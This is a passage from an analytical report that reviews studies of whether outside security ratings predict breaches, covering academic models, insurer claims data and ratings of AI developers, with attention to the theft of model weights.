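To forecast a breach, a researcher needs data from before it happened, so Liu and colleagues collected all their configuration data by July 2013 and used only incidents from August 2013 onwards.

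A smaller mismatch remained in the blacklist data. Each victim's data came from the two months before the month of its own incident, while the non-victims' data came from the two months before the first incident in the group. If the blacklists grew or shrank over the year, the model could have learned to tell the periods apart instead of the organisations. This probably did not matter much, because accuracy was similar in the one-year test, where both groups' data came from the same two months.

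Sarabi and colleagues visited the websites after the incidents, so they avoid calling their results forecasts. An organisation may redesign its website or buy new protection after a breach, so the model might have picked up the consequences of breaches as well as the warning signs. To check, the researchers repeated the test with old copies of the pages from the Internet Archive, using the latest copy from before the incident for each victim. Accuracy fell for every set of incidents, most of all for ransomware.

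Missing data seems to account for most of this decline, rather than the original results having depended on changes made after the breaches. The researchers explain that the archived pages are less complete and yielded only 590 technology features instead of 1,013. When they limited the recent data to the same 590, the accuracy fell by nearly as much. They still say that accumulating live data would be a better way to test prediction, but their own data did not yet go back far enough.

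The 2026 reconstruction has a more serious timing problem. Fesenko and colleagues took their configuration data from December 2024, but their 30-day test used incidents from 2024 and 2025, so they measured the configuration after nearly all of the 2024 incidents. The one-year test used incidents from 2023 and 2024, so almost none of its configuration data predated them. The blacklist data do not have this problem, because the lists have daily records from 2019 onwards.

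It is hard to know whether late measurements made the model look better or worse. Repairs after a breach would make a victim look safer than it had been and hide a real warning sign, but a victim still recovering from the attack might look worse than before, which would create a false one. Because there was only one snapshot, an organisation in both groups had the same configuration data each time, so these data could not help the model identify when the organisation was at risk. A fairer test of network data would use only incidents from 2025, or a series of snapshots from different years.

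A related problem is that databases sometimes record when a newspaper reported an incident instead of when it happened. Fesenko and colleagues corrected 4,700 dates, typically by 25 days, which is most of a 30-day forecasting period. Of 48 records they checked by hand, 44 had the right date, up from 37 before the correction. Where a date is still too late, the news-based model may have had access to articles about the breach it was supposed to predict.

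This is an even bigger concern with the 98.4% result in *STRisk*. Hammouchi and colleagues collected tweets from January 2016 to September 2019, regardless of when each breach took place. People tend to post about a company after it has been hacked, so the model could have learned to recognise the reaction to a breach. One of the paper's example tweets about a victim concerns hackers who hid a backdoor in a similar product.

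The researchers also ran a test that avoids this problem by using only information from before each breach. It covered breaches from March 2020 to March 2021. The model identified 42.85% of the victims with three months of data and 71.42% with six months. The same kind of model had identified 93% in the main test.

Even the lower figures are hard to interpret. The test included only breached organisations, so it gives no false positive rate, and a model that flagged every organisation would have scored 100%. The number of breaches may also have been small. The two percentages match 3/7 and 5/7, which would be a strange coincidence in a sample of hundreds.

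### Breaches that nobody reported

The comparison groups probably contain some victims, because an organisation may never discover a breach or may not disclose it. Liu and colleagues thought incidents were "vastly under reported".

If breached organisations failed to report at random, the models would look worse than they are. Suppose a model flags 80% of 100 breached organisations and 10% of 900 unbreached ones, but only half of the breached organisations report anything. The researchers will count the other 50 as non-victims. The model correctly flags 40 of these, but they will be counted as false positives along with the 90 real non-victims it flags. Its false positive rate will therefore appear to be 130 out of 950, or 13.7%, instead of 10%.

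Some breaches are more likely to be reported than others, however. European law requires organisations to report losses of personal data that put people at high risk, so a hospital that loses patient records has to disclose it, while a manufacturer that loses a design may not have to. A model trained on public reports therefore partly learns which organisations disclose their breaches. This would not show up in the tests, because the researchers check the model's predictions against the same public reports. The European rule would not require an AI developer to disclose a theft of model weights unless the thief also took such personal data.

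Liu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by changing some labels at random. Relabelling victims as non-victims made no difference, because the pool of non-victims was so large that hardly any of the relabelled victims ended up in a training sample. Relabelling 20% of the non-victims as victims slightly reduced the true positive rate. These results suggest that random errors do little harm, but the test did not cover whole industries or countries where breaches go undisclosed.

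Hammouchi and colleagues tried to find the unreported breaches. They combined six models to look for supposed non-victims that resembled victims, and relabelled 347 of the 3,016 as victims based on the models' output rather than evidence of a breach. They then trained and tested their final models on the new labels, which counted as victims many organisations with no reported breach (about 30% of all victims).

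This makes the test partly circular. The final models use the same data as the models used to assign the new labels, so they will tend to agree even if the labels are wrong. The researchers checked their method by hiding the labels of a tenth of the known victims, and it recovered 82% of those labels. This is evidence that the method can find hidden victims, but it does not show how many non-victims the method relabels by mistake.

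### Ranking many organisations and judging one

Across thousands of organisations of different kinds, outside data can identify a group in which reported incidents are more common than in the rest. Several research teams have found this using different incident databases and types of data. The 2026 study, which has the most careful comparison group, still has an AUC well above chance, although its timing error leaves the exact figure in doubt. An insurer with thousands of customers could use a model based on this data to decide which ones to inspect first, and would benefit even if the model were wrong about many of them.

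Comparing two similar organisations is much harder. Suppose a study has 100 victims (80 universities and 20 software companies) and 100 non-victims (10 universities and 90 software companies). A model gives every university the same high score and every software company the same low one. Of the 10,000 pairs of a victim and a non-victim, the model ranks 7,200 correctly (80 × 90) and 200 incorrectly (20 × 10). The remaining 2,600 are ties between organisations of the same type. The model's AUC is 85%, which would be a respectable result in this field.

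The model gives all 110 software companies the same score, so its AUC among them is 50% and it cannot rank them by risk. Real models use more than an organisation's sector and would probably do better, but the headline AUCs cover all sectors together, so we cannot tell from them how much better. The leading AI developers are more like these software companies than the full sample, as they work in the same industry and are all well known. None of these studies reports separate results for AI developers.

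The probabilities from Sarabi and colleagues' combined model closely matched the observed frequencies, but about 31% of the websites in their sample belonged to victims. The share of ordinary organisations that report an incident in a given year is presumably far lower, so a score of 40% does not mean a 40% chance of a breach next year. An analyst would have to adjust the score for the real base rate before using it as a probability.

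Liu and colleagues say their method is not meant to predict highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. They see the score as closer to the likelihood that an organisation falls victim if someone targets it. This may be good enough for most organisations, because criminals target so many of them. The risk of weight theft, however, depends heavily on who is attacking and how hard they try, and an attacker with a year and a hundred specialists can succeed even if the target has managed its certificates properly.

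## What have rating companies and insurers found, and how independent is it?

Academic researchers mostly have to rely on incidents that became public. Insurers also know about some unpublicized incidents, because customers must report them to make a claim. In recent years, insurance brokers have compared these reports with security ratings. The worst-rated companies had several times as many incidents as the best-rated ones, but nearly everyone who has run such a test has a commercial interest in the result.

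### Bitsight ratings and insurance claims

Bitsight gave the insurance broker Marsh McLennan its ratings of 365,000 organisations, about 12,000 of which had bought cyber insurance through the broker. Many were insured in more than one year, so the data cover almost 16,000 company-years from 2018 to 2021. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* counts malicious attacks that led to a claim or a notice to the insurer. The rate was 2.35%, or fewer than 380 incidents. The ratings date from the beginning of each year, so the study avoids the timing problems of several academic studies.

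Marsh McLennan measured the relationship with the rank-biserial correlation, which compares every company that had an incident with every company that did not. The correlation is the share of these pairs in which the victim has the higher rating, minus the share in which it has the lower one. If victims have the lower rating in 60% of pairs and the higher one in 40%, the correlation is −0.2. A perfect rating would score −1 and a useless one 0. The correlation is AUC on a different scale (correlation = 1 − 2 × AUC), so −0.2 corresponds to an AUC of 60% and −0.5 to one of 75%.

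The 95% confidence interval lay entirely below zero for the overall rating and 13 risk vectors. The strongest vector was patching cadence, which combines how many important flaws an organisation's systems have with how quickly it fixes them. Outdated desktop software, unwanted programs on company devices and outdated mobile software came next. Bitsight gave the most informative vectors too little weight, so the overall rating came only fifth and ranked these companies less accurately than patching cadence alone.

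Marsh McLennan also compared the frequency of incidents in different rating bands.

| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, compared with companies rated 750 or more |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

The relative differences between bands are large, but the baseline rate is low. Companies rated 750 or more must have had an incident rate below the 2.35% average, since every other band had a higher rate. The rate in the lowest band was 4.8 times as high as theirs, so it was below 11.3%, and at least 88% of companies in that band had no recorded incident in a given year.

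These figures also limit how well the bands can rank companies. The AUC would be highest, at about 69%, if about 31% of companies were in the lowest band and the rest in the highest. The lowest band would then contain 69% of the victims and 30% of the non-victims. Distinguishing between companies within a band could raise the AUC further. Most of the academic AUCs are above 69%, perhaps because insured companies resemble one another more than breach victims resemble a random list of organisations.

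A risk vector can also show a large difference in risk and still be of little use. One vector records machines that try to contact services they have no reason to contact. Companies graded below A on it were 4.2 times as likely to have an incident as those graded A, yet it ranked last of the 13 vectors. Presumably so few companies fell below an A that the grade rarely distinguished one company from another.

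Bitsight's publicity made the study sound much bigger than it was. Marsh McLennan had matched incident data for about 12,000 organisations, or 3% of the 365,000 that Bitsight cited. Bitsight (2022) wrote in its press release that Marsh McLennan had analysed performance data on 365,000 organisations. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study* (2022), a help page, describes a comparison of 365,000 organisations with and without incidents. *2024 Bitsight Ratings Algorithm Update* (Al Rashid, Yang and Almeida, 2024) refers to incident data from 365,000 organisations.

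### How much of this is company size?

Marsh McLennan carried out a similar study with SecurityScorecard, covering about 12,000 organisations from 2019 to 2021. SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* reports an incident rate of 3.1%, which includes accidents and warnings of possible claims. Seven measures correlated with incidents, most strongly endpoint security (such as whether staff use up-to-date browsers and operating systems) and patching cadence. The overall score was not one of the seven, although it was the best predictor in one industry, arts and entertainment. Unlike the table above, the paper doesn't give incident rates by score.

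It does give incident rates by revenue. They rise from 1.6% for companies with less than $100 million a year to 9.9% for those with more than $1 billion. This sixfold difference is larger than the one between Bitsight's highest and lowest bands. (The rates for the four revenue groups average about 3.9% when weighted by the number of companies, and the paper does not explain why this differs from the overall 3.1%.)

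Some of the extra incidents among companies with low Bitsight ratings may be due to their size, because large companies also have lower ratings. IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019) reports an average rating of 605 for companies in developed Europe worth over $5 billion, compared with 667 for those worth under $1 billion. Marsh McLennan does not report any adjustment for size.

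To adjust for industry, IHS Markit compared each company's rating with its industry's median and counted breaches in the following month. In North America, companies with lower ratings relative to their industry had more breaches fairly consistently. The pattern was less consistent in developed Europe, where the monthly breach rate was 0.27% for companies more than 200 points below their industry's median and 0.26% for those more than 200 points above it, though the 0.26% figure is based on a single breach.

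Bitsight's own comparison is larger but weaker. It covered 27,458 companies and 2,671 publicly disclosed breaches over two years, and found that companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have had a breach as those rated 700 or higher. However, the datasheet does not state whether the ratings date from before the breaches. Bitsight adjusts a company's rating for past incidents, so a rating taken after a breach would partly reflect that breach instead of predicting it.

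### A reinsurance broker's tests

Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, has tested data from several vendors, so it has less reason than a rating company to defend any particular score. But it also sells insurers a tool built on such data.

In *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023), Gallagher Re trained a model on revenue, industry and other basic facts about policyholders, together with Bitsight data from the day each policy began. It kept back 30% of the data to test the model. Revenue and industry predicted claims better than any outside measurement. Most of the 22 Bitsight scores, including the one for botnet infections, added nothing, largely because the scores overlapped with one another. The model identified the riskiest fifth of policyholders well but could hardly distinguish between the other four fifths.

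A year of patching data predicted insurance claims considerably better than a single day's data, which makes sense because almost any company can fall behind on patching for a week.

Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) covers about 62,000 companies in 67 countries and more than 1,000 claims. When companies were ranked using outside data alone, the riskiest fifth were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as the safest fifth. Adding revenue, industry, location and the policy's coverage limit raised the ratio to 6.93. Revenue was the best predictor, followed by the number of IPv4 addresses that Bitsight attributed to the company.

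One predictor had no obvious connection with security. Bitsight maps some companies' internet addresses partly by hand and others' by software alone, and the companies mapped partly by hand were more likely to make a claim, whatever their revenue. The manual work may find more machines, or a customer may already have asked Bitsight to look more closely at those companies.

### Ratings and hospital breaches

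The US government publishes health data breaches that affect more than 500 people, so researchers can study hospital breaches without an insurer's records. In *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, Choi and Johnson (2021) matched 257 hospitals that reported a breach between 2014 and 2019 with 331 similar hospitals that did not. They used Bitsight ratings from before each breach. Each extra rating point was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, so 100 extra points would be associated with about 45% lower odds (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰).

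Their statistical model compares each hospital with itself in other years. This is a strength, because a hospital's size and type hardly change from year to year and so cannot explain the result. It also means the 331 comparison hospitals contribute nothing to the estimate, since they have no breach year to compare with other years.

The probabilities in the paper are much less reliable. The abstract gives low-rated hospitals a 14% to 33% chance of a breach each year, while the body of the paper gives 38% for a rating of 400 and 49% for a rating of 300. The 38% estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 74.1%. None of these estimates applies to hospitals in general, because the sample was designed so that 44% of its hospitals had a breach, whereas 257 breaches among about 4,800 hospitals over six years is a rate of less than 1% a year. Comparing a hospital with itself also cancels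 out its usual level of risk, so the method cannot produce an absolute probability without a further assumption.

Many reported hospital breaches involve records that staff lost or disclosed by mistake. Scans can't detect a missing laptop, so if ratings do predict these breaches, the likely reason is security immaturity, as Edwards and colleagues proposed.

### Do different raters agree?

Different vendors' security ratings of the same company can disagree, which suggests that not all of them are accurate. Gallagher Re ranked the companies in one portfolio by the scores of five vendors and found the rankings inconsistent. It also found that vendors often gave the most weight to data with little or no value for predicting claims. Caramancion, Keskin and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, compared several methods on specific organisations and found some similarity, though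 the scores "do not entirely converge".

Raters can reasonably weight the same facts differently, but they also report different facts. CyberCompare, a consultancy that helps companies buy security products, asked several vendors to scan the same test domain and got significantly different findings. Some of this may come from scanning at different times or checking for different things, but a port is either open or closed at a given moment, so at least some of the vendors probably missed something or reported something that was not there.

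Gallagher Re names false findings as one reason insurers struggle to use scans. It also reports that some insurers have declined applicants because a scan found an exposed Remote Desktop service. An insurer could therefore decline a company because a scan wrongly attributed someone else's machine to it.

### Who buys insurance, and what they claim for

Claims data cover only insured companies, which are not a random sample. SecurityScorecard cites a Forrester report that only 55% of North American organisations have cyber insurance, and insurers choose among those that apply. In 2023 Gallagher Re found that 23 of 34 insurers used scans when deciding whom to insure and on what terms. The companies with the worst scan results are therefore the least likely to appear in the claims data. A badly rated company that did get insurance may have reassured the insurer in some other way, for instance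 with its answers about internal controls, and so may be safer than its rating suggests.

Insurers also change the risk after they sell a policy. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, points to evidence that insurers influence their customers' security. Some insurers warn customers when a scan reveals a dangerous fault, which may prevent the claim that the scan would have predicted. The effect is probably modest, since Gallagher Re reports that fewer than a quarter of customers respond to even the best of these schemes. The rating companies can fairly claim that these forms of selection tend to make ratings look less predictive in the studies than they would be among all companies.

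The type of incident these results cover is a bigger obstacle to applying them to weight theft. An insurer hears about an incident when it costs the customer money that the policy might cover. Ransomware stops a company from working and payment fraud takes its money, so the victim notices and has a loss to claim. An intruder who copies model weights disrupts nothing, and a developer that never notices the theft has no reason to contact its insurer.

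Different measurements also predict different types of insurance claim. In Gallagher Re's 2024 study, patching cadence was the best predictor of ransomware, and email settings were the best predictors of business email compromise, where a criminal takes over or imitates a company's email account, often to divert a payment. These categories are uncertain. *External Scanning for Insurance* (Georgiou, Pocock and Poynter, 2022) describes claims records full of inaccurate and misleading terms, which Gallagher Re had to sort using key words and staff judgement. None of the studies has a category for stolen model weights.

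### Raising the score without raising security

SecurityScorecard tells companies that work on its seven predictive factors can raise their rating and possibly lower their insurance premiums. A company that wants quick results will start with easy repairs, such as renewing certificates. If enough companies make these repairs just to improve their scores, a high score will no longer be good evidence that a company is careful, and a correlation measured in 2021 may not hold afterwards.

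A company's rating can also rise just because the rating formula changed. Bitsight gave patching cadence more weight in 2023, partly because of Marsh McLennan's findings. In July 2024 it cut how long a repaired flaw counts against a company from 300 days to 90. A flaw repaired 100 days earlier therefore stopped counting, although the company was no safer than the day before. The change was sensible because recent flaws provide most of the predictive power, and Al Rashid and colleagues found that the new version correlates with breaches about as well as the old one. But anyone comparing ratings from different years needs to check that the formula was the same.

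The best test would be whether companies that raise their ratings have fewer incidents afterwards. The insurance studies do not report this. Choi and Johnson come closest, because they compare the same hospital in different years, but their data cannot distinguish hospitals that became safer from those that improved only what Bitsight could see.

### Who supplied the data?

Most of these studies compare Bitsight's ratings with incident data from another organisation, but the two often have other ties. Help Net Security reported that Bitsight and Marsh McLennan were collaborating to help clients reduce their exposure to cyber risk. Intelligent Insurer's *Gallagher Re picks BitSight to unlock cyber-modelling insights* reported a partnership to combine Bitsight's data with Gallagher Re's analysis for insurers.

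| Study | Source of incidents | Connection with the rating company |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh McLennan on Bitsight | Marsh McLennan's clients | Commercial collaboration |
| SecurityScorecard with Marsh McLennan | Marsh McLennan's clients | Five of the nine project members came from SecurityScorecard |
| Bitsight's own comparison | Public disclosures | Bitsight's own staff did the analysis |
| IHS Markit | Public breaches recorded by Bitsight | Sold investment data based on the ratings |
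| Gallagher Re, 2024 | Its insurance clients | Commercial partnership |
| Choi and Johnson | US government | Johnson advised Bitsight in its early years and holds share options |

Marsh McLennan and Gallagher Re did not show Bitsight their claims, so Bitsight could not adjust its ratings to fit them. This is the strongest protection in any of these studies. But a rating company can still refuse to give data to a researcher it distrusts, and a broker can still choose not to publish a disappointing result, so the published studies may be more favourable than the full set of tests that companies have run. Outsiders cannot easily check the published studies because the ratings and the claims are both confidential.

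Bitsight uses the word "independent" loosely. Burton's *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk* applies it to the hospital study, although Johnson, one of the study's two researchers, had Bitsight stock options. The paper discloses the options and states that Bitsight provided no funding, and Choi, who has no connection with the company, did the statistical analysis. The Marsh McLennan paper is closer to marketing in places, advising companies to base their discussions with insurers on Bitsight's measurements and describing Bitsight's plans for future research.

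Still, some of the results are unflattering to the companies that published them, which makes them easier to believe. Bitsight published a study in which its main product came fifth, behind four of its own components. Gallagher Re, which sells a tool based on scans, reported that most scan data added nothing. Both brokers found that patching cadence was one of the best outside predictors, and so did the study with SecurityScorecard, which uses its own measurements. The most plausible explanation is that outside measurements have a real but modest relationship to insurance claims.

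### What an insurer gains from a weak signal

The rating companies' best reply to their critics is that a modest relationship can be worth a lot to an insurer. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, 5% of them make a claim each year (about the rate that Georgiou and colleagues report), and each customer in the riskiest fifth is 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as each of the others. The riskiest 2,000 customers will then make about 221 claims and the other 8,000 about 279. Dropping the riskiest fifth would reduce the insurer's claim rate from 5% to 3.5%.

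The financial effect of dropping an insurer's riskiest customers depends partly on each customer's premiums and claims. Gallagher Re estimated that removing the riskiest fifth of customers would reduce the loss ratio (claims paid as a share of premiums) by 16.35%. If that is a relative reduction, a loss ratio of 60% would fall to about 50%.

In the example, about 1,779 of the 2,000 rejected customers would not have made a claim that year, but the insurer saves more by avoiding the other 221 than it loses through these mistakes. Someone judging a single AI developer can't offset a mistake across thousands of other cases. If the leading developers all have fairly good ratings, they are among the four fifths of companies that were hardly distinguishable in Gallagher Re's model, and the differences between their ratings would be a poor guide even to ordinary insurance claims.

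## What have outside assessments of AI developers reported?

Several organisations have graded AI developers without access to their systems, and the grades can differ widely. OpenAI received a D in a 2025 scan of ten language-model providers, but came second of nine in a 2026 index of safety practices. Neither result measures how well OpenAI protects its weights. The most relevant evidence is a key to about 1,000 private models at one AI company, which was found in a search of public code.

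### Cybernews's letter grades

Cybernews, a security news site, runs the Business Digital Index, which grades companies from outside much as a rating company does. MadTech Mag's *Cybernews Business Digital Index reveals major shortcomings in corporate customer data security* (2024) lists the index's sources as search engines for internet-connected devices, databases of internet addresses and domains with bad reputations, and Cybernews's own scans. The index covers software patching, web security, email protection, system reputation, hosting, TLS configuration and breach history, none of which is specific to AI.

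In 2025 Cybernews applied the index to ten providers of large language models. According to Business News Wales' *Industry-wide Studies Reveal ‘Security Issues in Most AI Tools’* (2025), five received an A, OpenAI received a D, and Inflection AI received an F. All ten had faults in their TLS configuration, and only Anthropic and AI21 Labs avoided major hosting problems. ComplexDiscovery's *AI at Risk* adds that the American providers averaged 87.5 out of 100 and the Chinese ones 79.5, and that no Chinese provider received a grade above C.

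A fault that all ten providers share can't help anyone choose between them. The index also measures the share of staff who reuse leaked passwords, which it put at 35% for Perplexity AI and 33% for EleutherAI. EleutherAI is a research group that publishes its models' weights, so people can get them without a stolen password. Cybernews includes leaked credentials in its scores, but Bitsight and SecurityScorecard do not.

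The study's most widely repeated number is 1,140, which Tech.co's *Study* reported as the number of times OpenAI had suffered a security breach. ComplexDiscovery explains that in most of these incidents, malware had stolen login details from users' own devices, and OpenAI's systems were not breached. ComplexDiscovery is a secondary source, written partly with AI tools, and it gives no breakdown of the total. Its explanation is still much more plausible than Tech.co's version, because more than a thousand separate intrusions at one company would be extraordinary, while password theft by malware is common.

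A count of stolen logins depends heavily on how many customers a company has. Suppose malware steals the login of one customer in 100,000. A provider with 100 million customers would then have 1,000 "breaches" and a provider with one million would have 10, even if their security were identical. A stolen customer login normally gives access to one person's account, not to the weights. Stolen staff logins would be more worrying, but the total doesn't show whether any belonged to OpenAI's staff. Since breach history is part of the index, the count may have contributed to OpenAI's D.

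Cybernews's study of 52 popular AI web tools in February 2025 probably has the same problem. Security Today's *Analysis of AI Tools Shows 85 Percent Have Been Breached* (2025) reports that 84% of the tools had had at least one data breach, and 36% had had one in the past 30 days. By comparison, Marsh McLennan recorded incidents at 2.35% of insured companies in a year. If a random 36% of the tools had a breach each month, more than 99% would have one within a year (1 − 0.64¹²), yet 16% had never had one. It seems more likely that the same tools were recorded repeatedly, as they would be if Cybernews was counting stolen logins that turn up continually.

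The letter grades can also make the differences look larger than they are. The 52 tools averaged 85 out of 100, although 41% received a D or an F. The tools with those grades must have averaged at least 63, even if every other tool scored 100.

### A security score of 32 out of 100

In 2026 Cybernews ranked 500 AI companies on security, and their average score was 32 out of 100. This score isn't comparable to the previous year's 85 because the two figures measure different things. Orosa explains in *Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Firms, Security Only Averages 32 of 100* that the new score depends on whether a company has a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), one of two common security certifications, and a web page about trust and security. A company with excellent security but none of these would score zero.

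The ISO 27001 and SOC 2 certifications are the most informative of these items, because an auditor has to examine the company's internal controls. But the audit does not have to cover the systems that hold a model's weights.

In Cybernews's trustworthiness ranking of 500 AI companies, security makes up 20% of the total score and public reviews make up 35%. A company with no points for security could still score 80, and Cybernews names every company with 75 or more an "AI Trustworthiness Leader". The top three are Google, for Gemini, and two makers of meeting software, Krisp and Fireflies.ai, according to Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness*. Two of the four advisory board members work for the company that owns Cybernews.

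### Commercial ratings

Security rating companies also cover AI developers. UpGuard's *OpenAI Vendor Risk Report* rates OpenAI out of 950, using hundreds of checks on its websites, email, network, exposure to phishing and malware, and reputation. The rating relies on the same kinds of checks as other security ratings and has the same limits.

Even basic facts on SecurityScorecard's public pages can be uncertain. In February 2025, its *Anthropic Security Rating* listed Anthropic as a retail company with 3,400 internet addresses. The wrong industry probably had little effect on the score, since SecurityScorecard compares organisations with a similar number of addresses, but it could mislead a customer comparing Anthropic with its competitors.

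In July 2025 SecurityScorecard's *OpenAI Inc Security Rating* listed 1,000 addresses for OpenAI, less than a third of Anthropic's number. The difference probably reflects how each company rents and registers its machines, and how many of them SecurityScorecard could attribute to it, more than how many addresses each company needs. Neither number is a good guide to how many computers the company uses to train or run its models.

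### Keys left in public code

In its *Exposure Report* of November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz described a search for secrets that leading AI companies had left on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A secret is a key, token or password that gives access to a service, so a thief could use it directly. Wiz took the 50 private companies on a Forbes list of leading AI businesses, which includes Anthropic, and excluded the few with no presence on GitHub. It found verified secrets from 65% of the rest.

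Wiz searched well beyond a company's current code, which is what a normal scan covers. It checked the history of changes, where a key can remain after a programmer deletes it from the latest version, along with deleted copies of projects, logs of automated jobs, and short pieces of code called gists. It also looked for the keys used by newer AI services, which standard scanners often miss.

Wiz also searched the personal accounts of people who worked for the companies. It started with each company's public list of GitHub members, then looked for other likely employees among the company's followers, contributors to its code and people with the company's name in their profiles. It checked these candidates by hand and with software. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public projects and only 14 members. Wiz found no leak at another company with 60 public projects and 28 members,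 contrary to its starting hypothesis that any AI company with a big enough presence on GitHub would have one.

In the most serious case, a deleted copy of a project contained a token for Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models. The token gave access to about 1,000 of one company's private models, so anyone who found it could presumably have downloaded their weights. Keys belonging to the company's employees also exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz did not have permission to name the company. This is the clearest example in these assessments of an outsider finding a way to reach closed weights, although some of the models may have been abandoned experiments, so their value is unclear.

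The other cases Wiz described were less directly related to model weights. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, had left a key to its own service in plain text. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had leaked keys that could let an attacker manage its account on a monitoring platform and list the account's members. Such a list would help the attacker decide whom to target.

LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or received no reply, and many companies had no official channel for receiving them. Poor handling of warnings may be a more worrying sign than the leaks themselves. Any company can leak a key by mistake, but one that doesn't receive warnings may leave the key working for months.

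About two thirds of the companies had leaked something, so a leak alone is weak evidence of which ones attackers will breach. Even if every company later breached had leaked a secret, learning of a leak would multiply the estimated probability of a breach by only 1/0.65, or about 1.5. What the secret gives access to matters more, but finding out usually requires trying it, which goes further than a rating company's scans.

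In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys, and DeepSeek secured it after Wiz reported the problem. Rating companies scan for this kind of fault. The exposure put customers' data at risk but had little to do with weight theft, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models.

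### Grades based on public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on documents instead of scans. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026. It also sent a survey to nine AI companies, five of which replied. Seven experts then graded the companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators that each expert could weight as they chose. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

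None of these is a grade for weight security. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their weights, which they rarely disclose. Many of the indicators are unrelated to theft, including watermarking, military use, and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Anthropic could therefore improve its overall grade without changing how it stores its models.

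The evidence behind the grades is more useful, because it includes what companies have promised in their safety frameworks.

| Developer | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Published commitment on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Maintain or improve the protections it calls ASL-3 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Security controls for models that reach its "High" level of capability |
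| Google DeepMind | C | C | RAND levels from SL2+ to SL4, depending on what the model can do |

Google DeepMind has the lowest frameworks grade of the three but the most specific security targets. It recommends SL2+ for models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that could speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. An outsider can tell from these targets which attackers Google DeepMind has in mind, from a lone professional at SL2 to a leading state agency at SL4, but not whether the company has met them. Google DeepMind has also adopted RAND's goals and principles without the concrete measures, so outsiders have no fixed list to check.

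DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral have published no safety framework of their own. This lowers their grades but is weak evidence about their security, since a company can protect its model weights well without describing how. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, also evaluates how AI companies try to avert catastrophic risks. When the 2026 index came out, the site had last been updated in September 2025, before the April 2026 versions of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks that the panel considered. The Future of Life Institute used the site's record of published safety research, which is not directly relevant to protecting weights.

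### Was Anthropic meeting its own standard?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka drew on public documents to argue, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own ASL-3 security standard. Under that standard, Anthropic had committed to strong protection against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams. But it runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If executives at one of these companies supported stealing the weights, its staff could get physical access to the machines that hold them, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract them.

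Much depends on how one reads the standard, which excluded sophisticated insiders. A cloud provider's staff could arguably count as insiders, although they don't work for Anthropic. The technical claim is also uncertain, because encryption and special hardware can make it harder to read weights from a machine, even for someone with physical access, and an outsider doesn't know how well Anthropic and its hosts have used these protections.

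A cloud provider would also risk its whole business by stealing from a customer. This is a good reason to think such a theft is unlikely, but it doesn't answer Habryka's argument, because the standard concerned whether the protection would work if someone attacked. Anthropic could therefore have broken its promise even if the risk from its cloud providers was very low. The standard also didn't cover the most sophisticated attacks by foreign intelligence services, so the risk from them could have been high even if Anthropic kept its promise.

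Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, the April 2026 version still commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, so it still matters what those protections must achieve.

### Why the grades disagree

OpenAI's D from Cybernews is consistent with its second place in the *AI Safety Index*. The panel credited OpenAI for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders test them, neither of which affects how well it configures its web servers. Malware on a customer's laptop likewise does not affect the quality of OpenAI's risk assessments.

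Google's results differ for a similar reason. Cybernews ranked Google first of 500 companies partly because it publishes clear policies on handling users' data. The Future of Life Institute ranked Google DeepMind third of nine and criticised it for not making clear who could halt a deployment without senior executives' approval. Neither judgement depends on how many Google employees can copy a model.

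The results for Anthropic and DeepSeek agree more closely. Anthropic came first in the *AI Safety Index* and was one of only two providers without major hosting problems in the Cybernews scan. DeepSeek received an F in the index and must have received a C or lower in the scan. This might reflect how careful each company is in general, as the idea of security immaturity would predict. But two companies are far too few to show a pattern, and DeepSeek publishes its weights, so it is a poor example for estimating the risk of theft.

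Comparing the grades with incidents after publication would be a better way to judge them. Earlier incidents can't be used to test the Business Digital Index, because its grades already include them. Business News Wales and Security Today report the Cybernews results without making such a comparison.

Even a favourable result would be weak evidence with so few companies. If three of the ten language-model providers later suffered a breach, there would be about a one in twelve chance that all three were among the five that did not receive an A, even if the grades did not predict breaches (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 8.3%). Wiz's larger sample would allow a stronger test, but Wiz has named only a few of the companies whose secrets it found, so other researchers can't check whether those companies had more breaches afterwards.

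## What does the breach history of AI developers show?

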